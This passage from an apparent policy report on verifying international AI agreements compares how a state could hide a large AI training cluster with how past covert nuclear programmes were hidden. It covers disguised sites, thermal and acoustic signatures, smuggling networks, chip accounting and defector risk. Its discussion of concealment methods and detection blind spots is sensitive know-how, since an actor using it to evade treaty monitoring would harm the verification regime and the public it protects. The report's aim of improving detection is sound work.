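Nuclear power would avoid the need for regular fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs ranging from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts of nuclear power in secret, though with some difficulty, to supply many small clusters. A single site with reactors producing 150 MW of electricity would give off around 500 MW of heat, assuming the reactors were about 30% efficient. That is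 20 times as much heat as al-Kibar.

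## Underground, industrial, military and underwater sites

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs roughly the same power and cooling wherever a state puts it. The site affects how much of the power use and heat outsiders can detect, and whether they recognise the source as a datacenter. Researchers who study AI treaties worry mainly about four kinds of site: ordinary industrial buildings, underground halls, the seabed and military compounds.

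Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as sites get smaller. They think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that inspectors could not rule it out with full confidence.

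Teague and colleagues think disguised industrial buildings are the easiest option for a cheating state, followed by underground sites, with the seabed far behind. They do not rank military sites. Their study is mainly about the sea and covers land sites in only a few sentences, so the ranking is an informed opinion. The table lists the main clues an observer could look for at each kind of site.

| Site | Construction | Operation | Maintenance |
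|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial building | New substation, generators or cooling units | Power use and heat that don't fit the stated business | Deliveries of server parts, visits by specialist technicians |
| Underground hall | Broken rock, tunnel entrances, new power supply | Warm air or water coming out of the ground | Traffic through a few entrances |
| Seabed | Pressure vessels in shipyards, cable-laying ships | Transformer hum, and warmer water in calm, shallow places | Ships returning to the same spot |
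| Military compound | A power supply too large for a base | Constant heat from one part of the compound | Civilian computer specialists and their deliveries |

### Industrial buildings

Colossus 1 in Memphis shows how quickly a factory can become an AI datacenter. Epoch AI dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when builders added a road at a former Electrolux factory. By September the building held about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the reference cluster. The conversion took less than five months, compared with up to two years for a large site on empty land. Because the hall already existed, analysts looking for cleared ground and new foundations would have found neither.

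The old factory housing Colossus 1 concealed the chips but not the equipment that powered them, though nobody was trying to hide the site. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) describes a low white building several football fields long, with workers digging up the surrounding land, a stream of construction trucks and more than a dozen generators burning gas. By May 2025 the site also had a new substation and large batteries, according to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

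Koopmanschap and Barten consider cooling equipment the best way to tell a datacenter from other buildings. They estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres and need a row of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

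This test works less well for the reference cluster, which would fill about 20,000 square metres at the same density. Many buildings of that size have cooling towers, so analysts would also have to judge the amount of cooling. Air conditioning for an office block that large might remove about 2 MW of heat, whereas the cluster would give off around 150 MW. The difference would be obvious at a supposed warehouse, but much less so at a metalworks or chemical plant.

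The main evidence that satellite images are good enough to find datacenters comes from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every datacenter above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their detection threshold rests on this one analysis. None of the buildings in the test were disguised.

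Some of the equipment may be indoors for ordinary reasons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and that substations may be too in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A building without visible chillers or transformers could still be a datacenter, although it would have to release its heat somewhere.

Maintenance is probably least revealing at an industrial site. Teague and colleagues point out that equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and that people coming and going attract little attention. Investigators would need to know what the shipments contained or who the workers were. Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers could help, because datacenters use many specialised components besides the chips.

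A state could also hide a cluster inside a declared datacenter. Baker and colleagues propose adapting the IAEA's design checks at nuclear plants to make sure the building has no hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power a site draws with what its declared chips should need, but they warn that this is difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI and other chips. An extra 150 MW would be easy to notice at a small site, but it is only about 12% of the IT power at Colossus 2.

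### Underground sites

Satellites photographed signs of tunnelling at both Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain. An AI cluster would need much more room than Fordow's centrifuges. If it took up 20,000 square metres in halls 6 metres high, builders would have to remove 120,000 cubic metres of solid rock, not counting the access tunnels. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so the waste would cover roughly 25 football pitches to a depth of one metre.

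Analysts would probably notice that much excavated rock, but they might not learn why it was dug out. Scher and Thiergart write that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but that these may not distinguish a datacenter from other underground structures. Teague and colleagues also mention old mines, where most of the digging happened long ago.

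An underground cluster would be easier to detect from its power use and heat than Fordow, which probably used less than 1 MW. A cluster would have to send about 150 MW of heat to the surface. Removing that heat in air warmed by 15 °C would require moving about 8,300 cubic metres of air a second. At a speed of 10 m per second, that air would need more than 800 square metres of openings. If water carried the heat, the warm water would have to go to a river, a lake or cooling towers outside. The site would also need a large electricity supply from outside, unless it had its own generators or reactor.

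An underground cluster should therefore be easier to find than Fordow was, at least once it is running. Before then, it could look like any other large tunnel project. A 100-day training run would leave analysts little time to act on the heat it gives off.

Repairs to an underground datacenter would add to the evidence, because technicians and spare parts have to pass through a few entrances, where satellites can photograph the traffic, as they did at Isfahan. This traffic would be harder to notice at a working mine, which has heavy traffic anyway.

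### Underwater sites

An underwater datacenter consists of sealed containers of servers on the seabed, with a cable to the shore for power and data. Seawater cools the servers, so the site needs no cooling towers. Microsoft tested a container with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater datacenters off Hainan and a partly submerged facility near Shanghai. Baker and colleagues warn that several methods of finding hidden datacenters would work poorly on underwater ones.

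Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater without being caught. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, whereas Microsoft's container used 240 kW and the Shanghai facility was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. At 2 MW per container, or pod, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods, which would occupy about 1.7 to 9 hectares if their centres were 15 to 30 m apart. Nobody has independently verified a fully submerged 2 MW pod. At 1 MW each, the cluster would need twice as many pods and twice the area.

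**Construction.** An underwater site would be easiest to detect while it was being built. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure vessels. Satellites can monitor those yards for unusual production. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the large power cables the cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their position, and radar satellites can help identify one that has switched off its transponder. However, a cable laid before the treaty took effect, or as part of apparently normal business, would not stand out.

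**Heat.** Once the pods are running, satellites are unlikely to detect them in open coastal water. The study estimates how much they would warm the sea with a simple heat balance:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of the water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4 million joules. A site 100 m wide that releases 200 MW of heat into a current of 0.17 m per second would therefore warm the water by 0.3 °C if the heat mixed through the top 10 m. Sea surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in relatively stable ocean basins, and coastal currents are usually faster than 0.17 m per second, which would make the rise smaller. In a calm lake, 150 MW would warm the water by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm surface layer mixes little with the water below. Thermal searches are therefore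 worthwhile in lakes and sheltered inlets but unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear power station. But that station has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its cooling water at the surface in one place.

**Sound.** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate the cluster's combined underwater sound level at 127 to 147 decibels at 1 m, compared with about 156 for a single offshore wind turbine. A floating microphone could probably detect the hum from 5 to 20 km away. The estimate is rough because the sound level could be wrong by 15 decibels either way, and the range also depends on the seabed and the weather.

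A microphone that close would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. It would also pick up the same frequencies from ships, oil platforms, wind farms and pumping stations. To confirm that the source was a datacenter, inspectors would probably need a small robotic submarine with sonar, which could cover the whole site in a few passes. An alert state could detect the submarine, so the treaty would have to allow such surveys. The study argues that refusing them would be suspicious. That seems only partly right, because a country with missile submarines has good reasons to keep foreign microphones away from its coast even if it isn't hiding a datacenter.

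Teague and colleagues regard maintenance as the main obstacle to training underwater. They cite Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix network faults by unplugging and reconnecting a part or cleaning dust off an optical fibre, which they can't do in a sealed pod on the seabed.

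The Llama 3 figure somewhat overstates the need for repairs because it counts interruptions, and software can move work off a broken machine so that the repair can wait. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's container failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But these were ordinary servers without AI chips, and the container's dry nitrogen atmosphere would not prevent the optical failures that the study describes as most serious. A large training run depends much more heavily on optical connections than ordinary servers do.

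Repairs would bring ships back to the same place repeatedly, which an observer could notice. The operator could instead install many spare machines and connections, but that would require more pods and more shipyard work, which could be noticed before the pods were deployed. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could overcome these problems only at great cost and with long delays, and that doing so would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency. Their low ranking of the seabed seems well supported. A disguised factory may be easier to detect once it is running, but technicians can reach it without a ship.

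### Military compounds

A state has an ordinary reason to keep people out of a military compound, and Syria used that reason to refuse inspectors access to three sites. Guards and fences are normal at an army base, but they would have drawn attention to Tarmiya or al-Kibar.

A construction site near Beijing shows how hard it is to judge such places from above. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military command centre about 30 km southwest of the city, covering some 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres). The newspaper relied on Planet Labs satellite images, according to Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025). Work began in mid-2024 and the images showed at least 100 cranes, according to Asia Times's summary of the report. Military experts believed the complex would contain fortified bunkers for China's leaders.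 Intelligence analysts reportedly call the site "Beijing Military City". Guards turned the newspaper's reporters away.

Experts disagreed even about the site's military purpose. The Tribune reported that Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the American agency that studies satellite imagery, saw several possible underground facilities linked by passageways but said he needed more information. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, thought the site looked more like an administrative centre or a large training base than a nuclear bunker.

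Joe Webster, who edits a newsletter on China and Russia, suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a datacenter for developing artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). He cited the site's size, its heavy security, signs of underground construction and a nearby lake that could provide cooling. He also wrote that his own non-specialist review had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

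The case for a datacenter is weak. The site's features hardly make one more likely, since a command centre would also be large, well guarded and partly underground. Webster is right that China would try to conceal any evidence of a secret programme, but this does not make up for the lack of evidence. American analysts made a similar argument about Iraq in 2002. Webster also suggests that the lake could partly mask the site's heat, but according to the calculation for underwater sites, a satellite has the best chance of seeing heat in calm inland water.

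Better evidence would be a power supply far larger than a headquarters needs, or cooling equipment that runs at the same high level day and night. The amount would matter because a bunker complex would also need some power and cooling. Thermal images can help show how hard the cooling equipment is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes one in which SatVu could tell which chillers and transformers were working.

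Builders can also block the view during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes a suspected missile silo in northern China that workers began in 2016 and kept under a large building for several years. Analysts could not confirm it was a silo, even though they had pictures from before and after and knew the area was used for missile training.

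Even a confirmed datacenter on a military base might be legal. Scher and Thiergart point out that some large datacenters run governments' classified networks, so states would resist letting foreign inspectors into them, and that many contain no AI chips. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory than rely on finding the buildings.

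## Buying the equipment: AI chips and nuclear supply networks

Another reason Scher and Thiergart give for tracking chips rather than buildings is that few companies make chips. Nuclear investigators have followed suspicious purchases since the 1970s. A state that can't make centrifuges has to buy them, or buy the parts and machine tools, and its suppliers, banks and shippers keep records. Investigators have often used these records to reconstruct what a state bought, but rarely to stop a programme early.

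### Iraq's suppliers in Europe

Iraq could buy most calutron parts freely, but its centrifuge programme depended on foreign help. Its engineers tried to make centrifuge parts in 1987 and 1988, but their machine tools were too poor and they had little experience of precision work. Albright (2002) writes in *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s* that late in 1988 they had to choose between waiting for a working prototype and ordering the equipment for a whole factory, which might be wasted if the design changed. They decided to order, because a delay would have given Western intelligence agencies more time to find out and interfere. They planned to make 1,000 centrifuges a year at Al Furat, and later 4,000. With Iraq's design, 1,500 machines could have produced about 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, which Albright counts as enough for one bomb.

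Iraq got much of its help through H+H Metalform, a German machine-tool firm with seven employees. In 1987 Iraq gave the firm a contract worth 27.4 million marks and took a half share in it, according to Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*. Three years earlier, the firm's annual sales had been about 1 million marks. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, its most important service was introducing Iraq to German centrifuge experts. One of them, Bruno Stemmler, flew to Baghdad in August 1988 with a stack of papers 20 to 30 cm thick. The papers included classified designs for the type of centrifuge used by Urenco, the European enrichment company. Iraq switched to this type from an older, less efficient American design.

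Iraq also bought control of Matrix Churchill, a leading British maker of machine tools. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, the company told the public and Western governments that its new owners were a group of European and Middle Eastern investors.

Some suppliers had good reason to be suspicious. In 1989, 22 members of Iraq's centrifuge programme took a course at the German firm Interatom, which had built enrichment cascades for Urenco. An Interatom official noticed that they were asking sensitive questions, but he raised it with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful. Khidir Hamza, who led Iraq's work on bomb design, tried to buy a metal foundry from the German firms Degussa and Leybold, claiming it was for tungsten. He later said that their representatives had seen through the story and were still willing to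 sell. If he is right, they understood what Iraq was doing years before the IAEA did. His team wondered whether the Germans were working for Western intelligence, and Iraq eventually declined the bid of about $120 million.

Investigators made much better use of these transactions after the war. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, by the United Nations commission that took over the non-nuclear inspections (UNMOVIC), identifies more than 200 foreign suppliers to the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks that handled the payments. Iraq could destroy its own copies of the paperwork but not the copies held abroad. Inspectors used the packaging on material for growing bacteria to trace one supplier, and learned how much it had sold. They used the figures to press Iraq into admitting part of its biological weapons programme in 1995.

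### Why some purchases served as warnings

A purchase is a useful warning sign if a secret programme would struggle without the item and few other customers want it. Investigators tracking centrifuge programmes have paid particular attention to purchases of maraging steel, frequency converters and vacuum equipment.

Maraging steel is an extremely strong nickel alloy. A centrifuge separates isotopes better the faster it spins, but the spinning wall has to withstand its own inertia. In a thin rotor,

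stress = density of the material × (wall speed)²

so the maximum speed depends on the ratio of strength to density. That limit is around 420 m per second for high-strength aluminium and above 500 for the best maraging steel. Manufacturers also use the steel in missiles and aircraft, but an order for thin tubes of it, made to a centrifuge's dimensions, would be hard to explain.

Frequency converters, also called inverters, power the centrifuge motors. The rotor of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is 10 cm across and its wall moves at about 350 m per second, so it turns roughly 1,100 times a second (350 ÷ 0.1π). Its motor needs alternating current of about the same frequency, but the public grid supplies only 50 or 60 cycles a second. Some other high-speed machines also need such converters.

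Vacuum pumps are the weakest of these warning signs. Centrifuges need them because a rotor would overheat in air, but chip factories and many laboratories use them too. A combination of purchases is much stronger evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists special alloys alongside oils, magnets, bearings and precision machine tools, most of which have innocent uses on their own. The CIA misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes partly because analysts gave too much weight to a single item.

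A good warning is useless if officials dismiss it. By October 1975, British and Dutch officials knew that Pakistan had approached Emerson, an American firm with operations in Britain, to buy inverters. According to *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a summary of British government papers, they let the matter pass because the model was unclassified, inverters had many other uses, and they did not yet regard Pakistan as a proliferation risk. Britain did not require export licences for converters with an output of 600 to 2,000 cycles a second until 9 November 1978, according to Hansard (1979), the record of parliamentary debates. That range would have included the IR-1's power supply.

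By then the licences could have only a limited effect. An MP claimed in 1979 that a third of one order had already reached Pakistan. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a document arguing that the buyer already had similar inverters, trained engineers and full design information, and could have an ordinary electronics firm make more. In December 1978 the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute.

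The export rules missed much more than inverters. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export rules, published a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment in 1978 that left out goods with other uses. The group closed this gap only after the discoveries in Iraq. Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* says that a secret programme, evidently Iraq's, had relied heavily on buying such goods and making the listed equipment from them. In April 1992, 27 countries agreed on a second list covering dual-use items (Hansard (1992)).

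Export controls can slow a programme even when they don't expose it. After Western governments tightened their rules on chemicals and missiles in the 1980s, Iraq ran short of ingredients for chemical weapons and its missile projects fell behind. It responded by using false end-user certificates, buying from suppliers in countries with weaker rules, and ordering more than it needed in case the rules became even stricter.

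### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan built his purchasing network in the 1970s for Pakistan's centrifuge programme and later used it to sell to others. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* dates his first major sale, to Iran, to 1987. In the mid-1990s Iran bought parts for about 500 early-model centrifuges, some of them retired from Pakistan's programme. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Khan also offered help to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample. They later told inspectors they had received nothing.

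Libya, the most ambitious customer, ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type in about 2000, then doubled the order. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the network needed about a million parts. It divided the work among companies in several countries. A workshop in Malaysia made aluminium parts, workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company built equipment for feeding in and removing the uranium gas. The parts went under false end-user certificates to Dubai, where Khan's associates repackaged them for Libya. The Malaysian workshop's owners seem not to have known what they were making. The IAEA lists 13 countries in which companies or middlemen took part.

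The most specialised parts, which make good warning signs, were also the hardest for the network to get from workshops that didn't know what the parts were for. The South African company tried and failed to make the maraging steel rotors. Libya received large quantities of components starting in December 2002, but the IAEA later established that they included no rotating parts, so Libya could not assemble even one complete machine from this order.

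Western governments were slow to stop Khan. By the early 1990s they suspected Pakistani help to Iran but did little about it. Albright and Hinderstein say Washington often put other priorities first. By 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. The CIA got inside the Malaysian company, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying cargo from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They removed five, which held thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment. The seizure gave Britain and the United States physical evidence for their negotiations with Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes in December.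 Pakistan arrested A. Q. Khan soon afterwards, and he confessed to selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

The investigators had informants and container numbers but still missed centrifuge parts from Turkey on the same ship. The parts went on to Libya, which later handed them over. The piping system from South Africa was discovered only after the seizure. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that it was designed to run 1,000 centrifuges. A customs officer without inside information would have had little chance of noticing either shipment.

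Machine learning may now make such trade easier to spot. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a project run with C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. The project used machine learning to search more than four million public trade records and found 50 new leads. Over two years, the US government placed export controls on at least ten of the companies and people the project identified. However, the method depends on the trade appearing in public records.

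### What an AI cluster needs

The table gives rough quantities for the reference cluster, assuming that it uses H100s and draws about 150 MW.

| Item | Amount needed | Makers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 100,000, in 12,500 servers | A few designers, most of which use one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan | Any company running AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | 500,000 stacks, five per chip | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Few outside AI and supercomputing |
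| Network switches | A few thousand | Several firms, using switching chips from a smaller number | Any large datacenter |
| Transformers | About 60 of 2.5 MW, plus a few large ones | Dozens of firms worldwide | Factories, railways, power companies |
| Cooling | Five large cooling towers or around 100 air-cooled chillers | Many firms | Factories and large buildings |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Finished AI chips such as the H100 already include it, so only a state that makes its own AI chips has to order it separately. Such orders are therefore a good warning of domestic production. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024.

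Purchases of transformers and cooling equipment are a poor warning sign of a hidden datacenter because so many other customers buy them. Suppliers could still help inspectors confirm a suspicion, for example if a warehouse company had ordered 60 transformers and 100 chillers, more than a warehouse would normally need.

A plant the size of Fordow needs 3,000 centrifuges, or about 300,000 parts at Albright and Hinderstein's count of 100 per machine. The reference cluster needs 33 times as many chips as that plant needs centrifuges. At the prices in the two largest alleged smuggling cases, described below, the chips would cost $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, and payments that large give investigators more to find. By comparison, the CIA believed that Libya had paid Khan $100 million, and Libyan officials put the figure at $200 million.

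AI chips are far more common than centrifuges. If inspectors find an undeclared shipment of centrifuge rotors, they can be fairly sure that something is wrong, but thousands of companies buy AI chips openly. The world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the reference cluster would be less than half a percent of the total. Investigators of a hidden AI cluster would therefore have to look for chips missing from the count, rather than for rare purchases as centrifuge investigators do.

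### Chip smuggling as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that China received 660,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is equivalent to about three to sixteen reference clusters, and the median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

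Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, or that seem to be missing. These come to nearly 300,000 H100e, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent most of them on to China. The prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and Epoch allows in its model for the possibility that none did.

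Epoch then adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. It assumed investigators had detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. These figures are mostly informed guesswork, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Journalists found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by each seller's likely sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who imported chips without a dealer.

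| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the higher figure because Epoch averaged simulated values from two distributions with long upper tails. The newsletter ChinaTalk made a similar estimate of 452,000 H100e. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, which Epoch also used in its resale method.

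Public records reveal only a small part of this trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS report published in September, describes three routes. On the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, through companies without the proper credentials. On the second, traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The documented purchases and shipments on these two routes total $15 million, about 1% of the cost of the reference cluster's chips. The third route is through companies with opaque ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, which had $4.6 billion of imports and whose owners have possible links to China. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true amount.

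The Chinese military also publicly requests restricted chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, studied thousands of its AI-related procurement documents and found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s. The documents don't show what the military received. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge how much it uses American chips, and the requests they describe are tiny compared with a training cluster. A state breaking a treaty would presumably stop publishing such tenders.

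Smuggling is an imperfect test of how a treaty would work. Most of the reported sales went to many separate buyers, often a few hundred chips at a time. One order of about 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, so a single buyer seeking 100,000 might attract more attention. Under a treaty, chip makers and exporting governments would also have a stronger reason to check where chips ended up. But journalists could count Chinese dealers because the dealers advertised, which a government collecting chips in secret would not need to do.

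The estimates show that export controls alone can miss enough chips to build several reference clusters. An inspector who relied on sales records would have to treat that many chips as unaccounted for.

### Counting chips from the factory

A chain of custody for chips would begin at the factory and end only when someone destroys them. The accounting works much like the IAEA's for uranium:

missing chips = opening stock + new chips and imports − exports and destroyed chips − chips counted at declared sites

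*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed version that would cover any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Chip designers, server makers and distributors would hand over several years of sales records, and officials would compare them with what owners declared. Owners could keep their chips but would have to move smaller clusters into monitored buildings. Governments might buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

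Under the proposal's demanding timetable, officials would start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would need about two years for the rest. This seems feasible for companies that cooperate, but is much less convincing for a government that intends to cheat, because its own officials would collect the declarations. The proposal relies on foreign inspectors, satellites and informants to check the declarations.

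Once inspectors have counted the chips at a site, they can use cameras and seals to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from several servers in known places. The time each answer took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by answering from elsewhere. Scher and colleagues do not expect today's chips to withstand a determined government.

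### A state that makes its own chips

China is the main example of a state that could avoid foreign suppliers. Outside estimates of its chip production are rough. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100 equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Nvidia H20s accounted for about 220,000 of these, which leaves about a million for other legal imports and chips made by Chinese companies.

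In 2025, Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each is equivalent to roughly three-quarters of an H100, so that would be around 450,000 H100e, or more than four reference clusters. Actual output may differ, partly because Chinese firms have struggled to get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity installed at Huawei's Horinger and Wuhu datacenters totaled 134,000 H100e in November 2026. The chips are also good enough for some training, since the Chinese developer Zhipu is reportedly using them for that.

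Foreign sales records would reveal little about these chips, so inspectors would have to work inside the factories. Advanced chip factories are enormous, expensive and few, and building one in secret would be very difficult. The greater risk is false accounting at a known factory, which could report working chips as rejects because many chips do fail their tests. At Huawei's planned rate of production, a state would need to hide more than a fifth of one year's output to equip the reference cluster, or about 6% a year over four years. Inspectors might miss the smaller discrepancy unless they watched the rejects being destroyed. Counting the memory would provide a second check, because every working chip needs a matching set.

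### The chips that already exist

Chain-of-custody accounting is weakest in its opening count. Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory, but they also need to know how many chips existed before the treaty and where they all were. By Epoch's median estimate, China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 5% error in the opening count would be enough to hide the reference cluster. The range of estimates for smuggled chips alone is 13 times as wide as that error. The problem would be no easier in the United States, where the same cluster would be less than 1% of the stock because the country has more than half of the world's chips.

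A government that expected a treaty could stockpile chips before it took effect. The stockpile would be very hard to find. The reference cluster's 12,500 servers take up about 2,000 cubic metres, less than an Olympic swimming pool, and need no power or cooling in storage. Chips normally become less valuable within a few years as newer ones come out, but a treaty that slowed chip development would help the stockpile keep its value.

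Iraq similarly hid centrifuge material from inspectors. In August 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected, it gave the IAEA 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. By then inspectors had spent four years in the country with the right to go anywhere.

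Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to begin tracking chips before there is a treaty. Each year of reliable records would leave inspectors with fewer chips to trace later. To find chips already missing by then, inspectors would have to rely on informants, or wait until the state plugged the chips in and look for the power they draw and the heat they give off.

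## Workforce size and the risk of defection

The more people a secret site needs, the more likely it is that somebody will talk. But most workers on past nuclear programmes could not have revealed much, because their managers told them only what they needed for their own jobs. The risk therefore depends more on how many workers understand the site's purpose than on how many work there.

### Headcounts, and who has to know

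The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had by far the largest workforce. Vincent Jones's official army history, *Manhattan* (1985), puts it at about 129,000 in June 1944, including 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women just out of high school watched dials and kept calutrons in adjustment without knowing that the machines enriched uranium. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that perhaps a thousand people had known the work involved atoms, and that only a few dozen had known its full meaning. The estimate of a few dozen must be too low, because hundreds of scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory knew they were designing a bomb.

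Later programmes were smaller. Iraq's is commonly said to have had about 7,000 scientists and technicians in 1990, not counting many of the builders. Albright wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1994 that South Africa's weapons plant employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, of whom some 20 built the bombs. It had 300 staff by 1989, about half of them working directly on weapons. The country's enrichment plant employed others. Nobody has published a reliable headcount for Fordow or al-Kibar.

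The US Chamber of Commerce estimated in 2017 that a typical large American datacenter employs 1,688 local workers during construction and supports 157 local jobs afterwards. These figures predate the AI boom, and a 150 MW site would probably need more electricians. The number of people who develop a model is easier to establish because AI companies often list them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The GPT-4 figure excludes staff at Microsoft, which supplied the datacenters, and the companies did not all define a contributor in the same way.

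| Programme | Approximate workforce | People who knew the purpose or had access |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 129,000 | Probably a few thousand |
| Iraq, 1990 | 7,000 or more | Not known |
| Dimona, Israel, mid-1980s | 2,700 | 150 with access to the hidden plant |
| South Africa's weapons plant, 1989 | 300 | About half |
| Reference cluster | 2,100 to 3,100, not all at once | 300 to 1,250 developers and some of the operators |

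By this rough count, the reference cluster would need fewer people than Iraq's programme and about as many as Dimona. The developers could work from another city and never learn where the chips were. The builders and technicians would know the location, and most would recognise a datacenter, but they might not know what it was training. Inspectors might therefore need a source from each group, or one source and good satellite pictures.

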